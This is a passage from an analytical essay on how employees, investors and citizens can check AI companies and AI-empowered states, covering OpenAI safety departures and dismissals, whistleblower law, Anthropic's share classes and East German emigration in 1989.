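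In October David Robinson explained in *The Atlantic* why he had quit OpenAI after three and a half years. He had helped draft the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Robinson argued that OpenAI releases systems and strengthens the safeguards when something goes wrong, and that this is no longer good enough. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of backup, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

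Unlike Sharma, Robinson gave details that readers could check. In one case, a monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training, but nobody stopped the run for two and a half hours, according to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a retelling of his essay by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻. He also wrote that he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns.

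OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. The company did not credit Robinson for these changes. It had shelved the launch of a new Astra model that failed its safety tests that same week, but the news came out several days before the essay. The people who ran those tests, and the managers who acted on the results, are more likely to have stopped the launch than anyone who resigned.

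### Three dismissals and two accounts

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the time Robinson's essay appeared. The news broke on 1 October. A week later the three published a letter to the company's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. OpenAI did not specify what the researchers had shared.

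The three deny mishandling anything. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored and, according to the letter, was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

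Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the messages. A company needs to keep some secrets, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule. But the three warned that the episode had made former colleagues afraid to speak, which could be true even if OpenAI's account is correct. Colleagues who cannot tell which rule the three broke will avoid anything that looks like what they did, including frank conversations with evaluators. OpenAI could reduce that fear, without admitting that it was wrong about the three, by publishing exactly what staff may tell an evaluator.

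The dismissals have no known effect on METR's findings, which it had published in late August, but they may affect the next investigation. An outside evaluator depends heavily on employees willing to explain what the documents leave out.

### What whistleblower laws protect

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting catastrophic risks or violations of the act. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers may not use contracts to prevent such reports, and the largest must provide an anonymous internal channel for them.

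The law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher probably qualifies, but an engineer who makes training faster and notices something alarming may not. The report must also go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or somebody inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. That list does not include newspapers or outside evaluators such as METR.

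In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The rules protect reports made inside the company or to the authorities, and in some circumstances they protect going public, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. If a worker shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. This burden of proof would matter in a dispute like the one at OpenAI, though it is uncertain how far European rules help someone employed in San Francisco.

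These laws lower c for a narrow range of complaints. They make an employee who knows that the company hid a dangerous test result much safer. But Coxon complained that companies are racing to build something they cannot control, and Hitzig complained about advertising. Neither complaint necessarily involves a breach of the law, so an authority may have nothing to investigate.

### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

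Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern AI, urged employees to resign on 8 October. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He does not expect government regulation in time, and he rejects each company's claim that it must win because its rivals are less responsible. He admits he ignored warnings about his own work for years because he wanted to keep doing it, and he suspects others are making the same mistake.

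Bengio also wants to hire people who leave AI companies. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. This gives people who leave somewhere to work, which most calls to resign do not. But if each researcher costs $1 million a year including computing power, $200 million would employ 40 people for five years, far fewer than the 1,300 who signed the July letter.

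He concedes that employees have "access to vastly more information and resources" than the public. This access matters because outsiders cannot test models they have never seen. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton, who left the team in August, describes another reason for staying. Many safety researchers believe that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place.

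Hirschman's worry about the departing school parents supports those who argue for staying. Suppose 20 people in a research group of 100 would refuse to approve an unsafe launch. If 15 of them take Bengio's advice and leave, and one in five of their replacements is equally firm, the group will have only eight such people. If people like them also stop applying, the number falls towards five. The company might then release a model that the original group would have stopped, and fewer employees could explain what was wrong with it.

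People who stay in an organization to change it can find it hard to leave even when their objections have little effect, as Hirschman described in his 1970 book. American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War stayed in government, hoping to moderate the policy. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections were expected and could be ignored. The worse the war went, the more important each of them thought it was to stay. In a passage that Bengio quotes, Coxon says that colleagues at Anthropic had similarly accepted that the race would happen, so they concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible. Employees can protect themselves against this by deciding in advance what would make them resign, and telling someone they trust.

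People who leave do not always lose their influence. Benton went to METR to show that independent checks are possible, so for him exit was a way to gain a more public voice. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, had left years before. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say over safety decisions, according to 华尔街见闻. But this influence still depends on the companies, since METR needs them to grant it access and Christiano needed OpenAI to invite him back.

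Employees who leave can also start another competitor. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 and founded Anthropic, which has presented itself as the company most concerned with safety. It gave worried researchers and customers an alternative, but it is also one of the two companies that Coxon accuses of racing.

Bengio's argument is most convincing for an engineer who fears the race but whose daily work speeds it up. If that engineer left, the company would lose their skills, with little harm to safety. The argument is least convincing for someone who can delay a launch or investigates incidents, as long as managers still act on what they report. A safety researcher whose reports no longer change anything has much less reason to stay, especially if an organization that evaluates AI systems is hiring.

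### Whether automated research weakens staff

The threat of November 2023 worked because OpenAI could not operate without its staff. AI systems that can do research may change that. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the tasks researchers had given them that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

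Agents that complete 46 per cent of these tasks do not necessarily replace 46 per cent of the staff, because somebody still has to choose the tasks and find out which results are wrong. Suppose a laboratory needs 1,000 such tasks done each week and has 100 researchers who can each do ten. If 90 of them walk out, the remaining ten can do 100 tasks without agents. Agents that succeed at 46 per cent of the tasks could in theory do another 460. But if each remaining researcher can supervise only 20 successful agent tasks a week on top of their own work, the agents add 200, for a total of 300. The walkout then reduces the laboratory's output by 70 per cent, compared with 90 per cent without agents.

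For now, agents may even make some employees harder to replace. The heaviest users at OpenAI ran up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents, and a person who can direct that much work well is valuable. An earlier OpenAI post from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), said that people still set the company's research priorities and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems". A small group with those skills could organize more easily than 700 people, but the company could also keep a small group loyal more cheaply, with very large grants of shares.

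Other employees would lose leverage first. Belfield expected universities to weaken employees' leverage by training more specialists, but that takes years, and a company can run more AI agents as soon as it has the computing power. Letters with thousands of signatures would then worry managers less, because fewer of the signatories would be hard to replace.

Automation also reduces the number of people who might object to a project or report it, for example from 50 to five if a project that once needed 50 researchers can be run by five people and many agents. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Employees who want a guaranteed right to talk to evaluators, or a formal say in launches, will probably find these easier to win before then.

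## What investors can achieve by selling and by voting

An investor can sell shares in a listed AI company in seconds, whereas an employee who resigns may give up millions of dollars. But unlike a resignation, the sale doesn't directly deprive the company of anything. The company got its money when it first issued the shares, and the sale only changes who owns them.

Selling can discipline a company only by lowering its share price. Suppose a company worth $100 billion raises $10 billion by issuing new shares. The new investors get about 9 per cent of the company. If it were worth only $50 billion, they would get about 17 per cent, leaving less for the existing owners. A lower share price thus raises the company's cost of capital, which is the return investors demand for their money. It also hurts employees who hold shares. Voting can discipline a company without moving the price, but only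 if the votes decide something.

### Why other buyers blunt divestment

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares selling and voting in a mathematical model. Each firm in the model pollutes unless it pays a fixed sum to clean up. The harm is spread over so many people that no investor notices their own share. Some investors are selfish, while others give some weight to strangers' welfare. Everyone knows how much harm a firm does and what it would cost to prevent, and managers try to make their firm's shares as valuable as possible. An AI developer deciding whether to pay for a safety measure faces a similar choice, except that people disagree widely about the size of the harm.

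If socially minded investors refuse to hold shares in polluting firms, the price of those shares falls. The firms' profits stay the same, so selfish investors buy more shares at the lower price. In the model, the share value falls only by the clean-up cost multiplied by the fraction of investors who divest.

For example, suppose there are 100 firms, cleaning up costs each firm $19 million, and investors expect to gain $38 million on each. Investors in the model buy shares in proportion to their expected gain. If 20 per cent of investors refuse to hold polluters, some firms clean up to attract them, until clean and polluting firms have the same market price, $3.8 million lower than before. Selfish investors now expect to gain $41.8 million on a polluting firm, so they each buy 10 per cent more shares. Socially minded investors expect only $22.8 million on a clean firm, because it has paid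 for the clean-up, so they each buy 40 per cent fewer. As a result, only 12 firms clean up, although 20 per cent of investors divested.

Divestors also give up profit, so investors will only divest if they care a good deal about strangers. In 1984 the chemical company DuPont could have paid $19 million to incinerate a toxic substance that it was releasing into the Ohio River, causing an estimated $350 million in harm. If every firm faced DuPont's choice, nobody in the model would divest unless some investors would give up at least 4 cents to spare strangers a dollar of harm. Once firms have cleaned up, divestors are also tempted to buy back shares in the remaining polluters, which cost the same and earn more.

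### When votes do better

Voting demands much less of an investor than selling does. When Broccardo and colleagues wrote, someone with $500,000 spread across the whole American stock market owned about one hundred-millionth of each company. Making DuPont incinerate its waste would have cost that person 19 cents and given everyone else a benefit of $331 million, net of the other shareholders' losses. Anyone who cared even slightly about strangers would vote for it. Selfish shareholders can't undo the result by buying more shares at a discount, because once a majority approves the change, every owner pays for it, as with a tax.

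The same vote would have cost an owner of 20 per cent of DuPont $3.8 million, so that owner would have needed to value a stranger's dollar at more than about one cent to vote that way. Broccardo and colleagues conclude that voting gives the best result for society if most shareholders care at least a little about others, while divestment usually does not. If most shareholders are purely selfish, voting achieves nothing, but divestment may still have some effect.

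This depends on several generous assumptions. The model assumes that the vote is binding, and somebody has to pay to put a proposal on the ballot. Most people also own shares through funds, which may not know what their savers want. Savers can use exit to get more voice by moving to a fund that votes as they would. Shareholders who counted the harm but ignored the cost of preventing it would vote for too much caution.

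The model also takes people's opinions as fixed, which leaves out one advantage of divestment. A divestment campaign makes news each time a famous university or pension fund joins, whereas a shareholder vote makes news perhaps twice. That publicity can persuade customers, voters and future employees even if the share price doesn't change.

The evidence that Broccardo and colleagues review mostly supports their conclusion. Divestment from apartheid South Africa had no detectable effect on the share prices of South African companies. Companies that received proposals from environmental activist investors reduced their toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions. But these companies had ordinary shareholders who could embarrass or overrule the managers by voting, and not every AI company does.

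### How much selling changes the cost of capital

Berk and van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, used three quantities to estimate the effect of divestment: how much money socially conscious investors have, how many firms they avoid, and how closely those firms' shares move with the rest of the market. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2025) reports that socially conscious investors held less than 2 per cent of American stock market wealth and avoided about a quarter of firms. Large portfolios of avoided and acceptable shares rose and fell together, so other investors would need little inducement to swap one for the other.

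On these figures, divestment changed the cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point. A company raising $10 billion would have to offer investors an extra $440,000 a year. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies* reports that an earlier version of the study used a much higher count of ethical investors, which raised the effect to 8 basis points, or $8 million a year on $10 billion. The researchers still considered this too little to change any firm's investment decisions.

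Other research has found much larger differences in expected returns between companies. Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) cites a 2019 study of ESG scores, which rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Shares in companies with a markedly lower score (by one standard deviation) had expected returns 0.13 percentage points a month higher. That is about 1.6 percentage points a year, or $156 million on $10 billion.

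The two results are not directly comparable. Berk and van Binsbergen isolated the effect of investors refusing to hold certain shares. A company with a low score may have to offer higher returns both for that reason and because investors expect lawsuits or new regulation. The smaller estimate is more relevant to someone planning a divestment campaign, but it might be too low for AI companies if no other shares behave like theirs.

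Investors who sell because they expect profits to fall lower the share price much more than investors who sell because they object to a company's conduct. If a pension fund sells because it thinks a developer is reckless, a buyer who expects the same profits as before will take the shares at almost the same price. If the fund sells because the developer has delayed its best product by a year, other investors will probably lower their estimates of the company's value too. Selling therefore conveys investors' worries about profit much better than their worries about harm to other people. Because investors respond to lost profit, people who want AI companies to be careful could try to make harm expensive for the companies, for example through liability law.

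### Who has the votes at Anthropic

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. It calls its governance structure "novel" in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before selling shares to the public. The structure has five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What it decides | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
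| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote fills the other three seats on the board. If every Class A holder voted against the founders' candidates, the founders would still win by 50.1 per cent to 49.9. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the filing warns buyers of Class A shares that their votes will not normally change any result.

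Outside votes could matter if the founders fell out. If most of them can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. Class A holders would then control three board seats, but the trust would still fill the other four.

Large investors have no more say than small ones. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon holds 14.6 per cent of the stock and Google 13.4 per cent, all without general votes. The seven founders each own far less. Each had about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, which amounts to roughly 9 per cent of the company for all seven at the $1.5 trillion valuation in AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

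In the model, founders have a stronger financial reason to resist caution than ordinary savers do. If a safety measure cut Anthropic's value by 1 per cent, or $15 billion, a saver who owned one hundred-millionth of the company would lose $150. Each founder would lose about $200 million, or $40 million after donating the 80 per cent of their shares that they have pledged. The model doesn't account for how much any particular person cares, so the founders might accept the loss anyway.

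Anthropic's investors had more formal power before the listing. As of early October, holders of voting preferred shares elected one of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. The new structure gives the founders and employees, acting together, the power to overrule the trust, according to the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

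### Reading a vote at a founder-controlled company

Meta is an older example of founder control at a listed company that develops AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds shares with extra votes. Anthropic's public shareholders are also outvoted, but its trust separately has the power to choose most of the board.

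The total vote on a shareholder proposal can be misleading when a founder holds most of the votes. Suppose shareholders ask a developer to publish the results of its safety tests. The founder has 60 per cent of the votes and opposes the proposal. Outside shareholders cast the other 40 per cent, with 24 per cent of the total in favour and 16 per cent against. The proposal gets only 24 per cent of all votes but 60 per cent of the outside votes. The founder can learn from the outside vote what other owners think, but those owners can't force the company to publish the results.

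Broccardo and colleagues expected founders who foresaw pressure from shareholders to protect themselves by issuing shares with unequal votes. Lichtenberg reports that 41 per cent of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years. Investors could refuse to buy shares with weak votes, but shares in technology companies that listed with several classes have, on average, returned more than comparable shares over their first three years.

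Investors also bought Anthropic's shares without ordinary voting rights. The company sold them above the expected price range and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares might have sold for even more with those rights, but investors clearly didn't consider them essential.

### Refusing to fund the next round

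An investor in a private company may struggle to sell, because there is no public market and the company often has to approve the buyer. But private companies that spend more than they earn need new money every year or two, and existing investors can decline to provide it. Declining leaves the company with less cash than it expected, whereas a sale between investors does not. A review that Broccardo and colleagues cite found that divestment had little lasting effect on listed share prices, but that exit from other kinds of investment can affect valuations and the cost of capital.

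Suppose a developer has enough cash for six months and needs $5 billion to continue. An investor expected to provide $2 billion can ask for an independent safety review first. The developer depends heavily on that investor (a high L) if nobody else can replace the money in time, but the demand will probably fail if five other funds are waiting to invest. Refusing to invest is most powerful when other investors treat it as a warning, because they may then refuse too.

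Private investors can also write their demands into a contract. Google had agreed to provide Anthropic with up to another $20 billion, subject to conditions, and the chipmaker AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and deployed its chips. At the listing, Google bought $10 billion of shares and AMD bought $2.5 billion, which counted towards those commitments. Zinner points out that Anthropic no longer has to meet conditions to get this $12.5 billion. Suppliers still have contractual rights over later financing and unpaid rent, but there is no evidence that they have used them to pressure the company.

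For now, Anthropic could survive a refusal by all its investors. Mowshowitz calculates that it had about $131 billion on hand in October, and it expected to keep another $117 billion from the share sales. Together these sums are about three and a half times the $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the year from the end of September. But its commitments over a longer period total roughly $900 billion. If its revenue falls short, it may have to ask investors for money again, which would give them more influence than their votes do.

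### What investors added in November 2023

When the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, the company was private and its investors had no vote that could remove the directors. Altman returned four days later after a staff revolt and "huge pressure from investors", as Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

Microsoft's clearest contribution was to offer OpenAI's staff jobs, which made their threat to resign credible. The investor gave employees a way to leave instead of selling its own stake. Selling OpenAI shares that weekend would have been almost pointless, since few people would want to buy part of a company that might soon lose all its staff. Investors could also threaten to withhold future funding, but the directors faced the more immediate threat of a mass resignation within days.

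The investors and the staff wanted the same thing at the same time, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. The investors would probably have had much less influence without the staff, because the directors' duty was to the non-profit's mission, not the investors' returns.

### When investors want faster growth

The investors who pressed for Altman's return, whatever their reasons, weakened a board that could have stopped a dangerous project. An AI company that is responsive to its investors will be careful only if the investors want it to be.

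Some investors have a financial reason to want AI developers to be careful about releases. A pension fund that owns a little of every listed company owns shares in the hospitals, banks and power companies that an AI accident could damage. If a hasty release earned a developer $10 billion but cost other listed companies $50 billion, the fund would lose more than it gained. But the fund's losses include only harm to companies it owns, and a fund that holds mostly AI shares might still favour the release.

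Companies also seem to expect investors to reward speed. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as presenting the use of AI to improve AI as central to its business plan, arguing that the company will lose to rivals if it fails at this, and playing down how much it would sacrifice for safety. This is only indirect evidence of what investors want, because a company may have legal reasons for describing itself to them as it does. Fortune quotes an expert who thinks that if OpenAI's structure stopped it from listing at a good valuation, the company might ask state attorneys general to relax the agreement that governs that structure. Investors could then weaken a safeguard by offering too little for the shares, even if they owned none.

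The argument for giving shareholders weak votes is that a company's leaders can then look beyond investors' immediate interests. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors who could balance investors' interests against the public's when its decisions would affect people far beyond the company, so the trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. Founders who control the general vote can also accept a bad quarter without fearing that shareholders will replace them.

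Founder control also makes a hostile takeover much harder. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and would be worth $110 billion if it abandoned a costly safety policy. A bidder could buy it for $104 billion, drop the policy and make $6 billion. Even shareholders who support the policy might sell, because each owns too little to stop the bid and could get a worse price by refusing. Broccardo and colleagues call the general tendency "amoral drift", though they note that American companies have other legal defences against such bids.

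But the same votes would protect founders who wanted to take more risks. Anthropic's safeguard against this is the trust, which could elect directors willing to stop them. Mowshowitz doubts the trust would do so, because he considers it a good governance body but not one focused on AI safety. Its four current trustees include a former head of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and trustees choose their own successors. If the founders and employees can overrule the trust, it is also weakest when both groups want to go faster.

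Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Shareholder votes can't fully protect that authority, because the share price would still fall after a delay. If it fell by 10 per cent, an employee with $1 million of Anthropic shares would lose $100,000, giving them a personal reason to want the model released.

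## Whether citizens can discipline a state that holds advanced AI

Shareholders who dislike how Anthropic's founders vote can sell their shares. Leaving is harder for citizens who dislike what their government does with AI, because another country has to admit them and their own may stop them at the border. A government can also jail people who complain. But citizens of a democracy can vote out the people in charge, which buyers of Anthropic's shares cannot do.

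Hirschman's four questions therefore have different answers in different countries. In a working democracy, citizens can speak out at little risk and elections make rulers listen, so citizens rarely need to threaten to emigrate. In an autocracy, speaking out is dangerous and no law makes rulers listen, so people's influence depends on whether their leaving or refusing to cooperate would hurt the rulers. Rulers' dependence on their citizens matters in democracies too, because rulers who need nobody's cooperation have less to fear from ignoring an election.

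### What a state needs from its people

In the 16th century a French student, Étienne de la Boétie, argued that even a tyrant depends on the consent of the population, and that people can withdraw it. Bleiker (1993) uses this idea in *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* to explain how unarmed crowds brought down a police state. In this sense, someone who hates the government but pays taxes and turns up for work still consents to it.

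| What the state needs | How people can withhold it | What might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Evade them, earn less or emigrate | Taxes on AI companies |
| Work | Strike, work slowly or emigrate | AI agents and robots |
| Soldiers and police | Refuse to serve or to shoot | Autonomous weapons or foreign troops |
| Officials | Resign, delay or leak | AI systems that process files and carry out orders |
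| Consent | Protest or ignore the rules | Surveillance that makes refusal dangerous |

Some of these refusals work much faster than others. A country can lose young workers for years before the government runs short of money, but a dictator may fall in an evening if soldiers refuse to shoot. Workers who are afraid to strike can also do their jobs badly. In *Chipping Away at the State*, Kopstein puts more weight on this everyday resistance by East German workers than on the crowds of 1989.

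### How emigration kept East Germany quiet

East Germans rebelled in June 1953, when strikes and demonstrations spread across the country, but Soviet troops crushed them. Lohmann notes that mass demonstrations were unheard of for the next 36 years. People left instead, and by the early 1960s more than two and a half million had gone to West Germany. In August 1961 the government built the Berlin Wall to stop them.

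This looks like the trade-off Hirschman described in 1970, in which the people most likely to protest are the ones who leave. East Germans had an unusually good alternative, since West Germany gave them citizenship automatically and they already spoke the language. Poles had no comparable country to move to, and they protested more. But protest was also riskier in East Germany, which was on the front line of the Cold War and had no independent institution as strong as Poland's Catholic Church, so emigration was probably only part of the reason East Germans protested less.

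Even after 1961, at least 10,000 East Germans a year reached the West, some of them because the state let opponents leave as a "targeted safety valve". *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, which draws on over 20,000 pages of emigration applications, found that the authorities also punished opponents for applying. Pensioners were more likely than others to get permission and professionals less likely, which roughly indicates whom the regime thought it needed.

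In 1983 East Germany was close to bankruptcy. West Germany offered it two loans of a billion marks each if it relaxed its travel rules, and the Soviet Union, which wanted a disarmament agreement, pressed it to make humanitarian concessions. The East German government began to accept applications from anyone with family abroad. First-time applications rose from about 10,300 a year to 57,600 in 1984, and over two years about 65,200 more people left than usual. Officials hoped that letting out criminals and troublemakers would end the demand to emigrate.

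*A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* (2025) tests whether this worked, using East Germany's secret crime records for eight years between 1976 and 1989. It compares how crime changed in counties with above-median and below-median emigration in 1984. For example, if illegal border crossings rose by 30 in the high-emigration counties and by 10 in the others, the method attributes the extra 20 to emigration. This assumes that crime would otherwise have changed in the same way in both groups, whose earlier trends were mostly similar.

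The policy seemed to succeed at first. In 1985 illegal border crossings fell by about 15 per cent in the counties that had lost more people, relative to the others, but by 1987 they were rising sharply. Over the whole period after the reform, the extra rise in these counties was more than twice the earlier average, and petitions about exit visas rose by about half. Ordinary crime fell by about 9 per cent, but the fall disappears when the figures are adjusted for the smaller population.

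People who left gave friends and relatives a contact in the West and showed them what worked. Applicants had learned that the authorities were more likely to release someone who made trouble, so they quit their jobs, refused to vote or tied white ribbons to their car aerials. An internal government report estimated that every permitted exit produced one or two new applicants.

The study shows that letting critics leave can teach others to behave like critics. The historian Rebecca Scott used the phrase "voice in pursuit of exit" for similar behaviour among slaves in 19th-century Cuba, who took their masters to court to win their freedom. Because the study measures crimes and petitions, it can't show that emigration caused political protest.

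### How emigration set off protest in 1989

Hungary began dismantling the fences on its border with Austria in May 1989. In August, 661 East Germans fled across the border during a picnic, while thousands of others crowded into West German embassies in Prague, Warsaw and Budapest. On 11 September Hungary opened the border to them completely, and 15,000 reached the West within three days.

Every Monday, after a service at the Nikolaikirche, a Protestant church, people in Leipzig gathered to demand reform. On 2 October police violently broke up a crowd of 25,000. A week later 70,000 came, and the week after that 120,000. Erich Honecker, who had led the country since 1971, lost power on 18 October. On 4 November more than half a million people marched in East Berlin, and on 9 November the government announced that anyone could travel abroad, which opened the Berlin Wall that night. These are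 Bleiker's figures, and others are lower. Lohmann, for instance, puts the largest Leipzig crowd at just over 300,000, compared with Bleiker's nearly half a million.

Detlef Pollack, a sociologist in Leipzig who had watched the demonstrations, pointed out that emigration and protest had grown together in East Germany, although Hirschman's theory mostly treated them as rivals. Hirschman (1993) accepted the point in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* and tried to explain why exit and voice "now worked hand in glove" after undermining each other for four decades.

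The exodus from East Germany in 1989 encouraged protest partly because it made the state look too weak to stop either one. The departures were also more visible than in 1984, when people had left "secretly, softly, and silently", as a Protestant bishop complained. In 1989 refugees filled embassies and special trains. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, argues that the mass exit gave protesters a focal point, an event that many people could rally around without an organizer.

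Loyalty mattered too. In early September, some Leipzig demonstrators chanted "We want out", while others wanted to stay and reform the country, and the two groups marched separately. Those who wanted to stay adopted the slogan "We're staying here". Activists told Hirschman in 1992 that some of them had meant it as a threat that the state would not get rid of them.

Gehlbach summarizes a 2003 study by Pfaff and Kim that compared emigration and protest across East German localities. More emigration went with more protest where few people had left, but with less protest where many had left. A plausible reason is that a few departures show neighbours that others are unhappy too, whereas many departures take away the people who would have organized a march. On this evidence, Hirschman's view that emigration weakens protest holds only where emigration is heavy.

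### Why the regime gave way

By early November about 10,000 people were leaving each day, most of them young. Hospitals, public transport and factories ran short of staff, and the soldiers sent to fill in could not replace all the workers who had left. One East German estimate put the lost work at about a million marks for each emigrant. Günter Schabowski, the government's spokesman, later wrote that the new leaders had concluded the state could not survive if the exodus continued. They also feared a general strike.

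Some German scholars therefore called 1989 an "exit revolution". Bleiker disagrees, because the largest demonstrations came just before each of the leadership's main concessions. That timing suggests the protests mattered, but emigration was peaking in the same weeks, so nobody can separate the effects of the two.

In 1989, East Germany's leaders also had no one to shoot protesters for them. They had survived a revolt in 1953 without their own people's support because the Soviet Union sent troops, but by 1989 it was no longer willing to do so. East Germany needed its workers in both years, but only in 1989 did it also need its own citizens to put down the protests. A government with reliable autonomous weapons would never need its citizens to put down a revolt, just as East Germany's leaders did not in 1953.

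### How AI could end the need for citizens

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how AI could remove most of the needs in the table, which he presents as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility.

Carvalho, following the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, argues that European elites of the 19th and 20th centuries extended the vote and paid for public services mainly to prevent unrest, because riots threatened their safety and strikes stopped their factories. The elites also needed healthy workers who could read, which gave them a reason to pay for schools and hospitals.

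Next, AI replaces those workers. Earlier machines took over heavy manual work, and people moved to jobs that required more thought. AI competes with them at thinking, so there may be no better job to move to. Carvalho illustrates this with a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. An AI system gets $100,000 and three months to research a market, design a product, find a manufacturer and sell the product. If it succeeds, the business needs no one except the owner of the $100,000.

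Robots then do the same for physical work and for fighting. A country's output and military strength have always depended on the number, health and skill of its people. Without that link, Carvalho argues, the elite has "no material interest" in the population's welfare. Even feudal lords depended more on their people, because they could not farm their own land or keep their own accounts.

The rich might eventually stop trading with everyone else. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars and spends the money on food, cooks and gardeners, and the state taxes the profits, the wages and the purchases. If the family converts the factory to make robots that grow its food and clean its house, it no longer sells anything or hires anyone, so the state loses most of that tax revenue.

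By this stage the elite has lost its reasons to keep democracy. People who expect a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, assume that somebody will still have a motive to pay it. Carvalho thinks the elite would be more likely to dismantle public education, health care and pensions. This part of the argument doesn't depend on a few companies dominating AI, because cheap AI that anyone could run would replace workers just as well.

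A state could grow richer while becoming less dependent on its workers, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose ten million workers each pay $10,000 a year in tax, and companies pay another $25 billion. If a million workers emigrate, the state loses $10 billion a year, or 8 per cent of its revenue. Now suppose automation cuts each worker's tax to $4,000, while taxes on AI companies bring in $160 billion. The same emigration then costs the state only $4 billion, or 2 per cent. If the state also spends $6,000 a year on services for each worker, it has a net gain of $2 billion a year when a million leave. These citizens can no longer meet the earlier game's condition on dependence (L).

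### Two related arguments

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming a hostile elite. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to run them. Replacing a person with an AI system can be sensible in each case, as when a tax office automates its appeals because the software is quicker and cheaper. But after thousands of such decisions, few people are left whose refusal would matter. Leaders may lose control too, since they would also depend on systems they don't understand. There may then be nobody able to choose to be generous, as Carvalho's elite in principle could.

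*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI with oil. A government that relies on oil revenue has less reason to educate its people or seek their consent to taxes, and many such governments are corrupt or autocratic. Drago and Laine expect income from AI to similarly weaken the incentive to invest in people.

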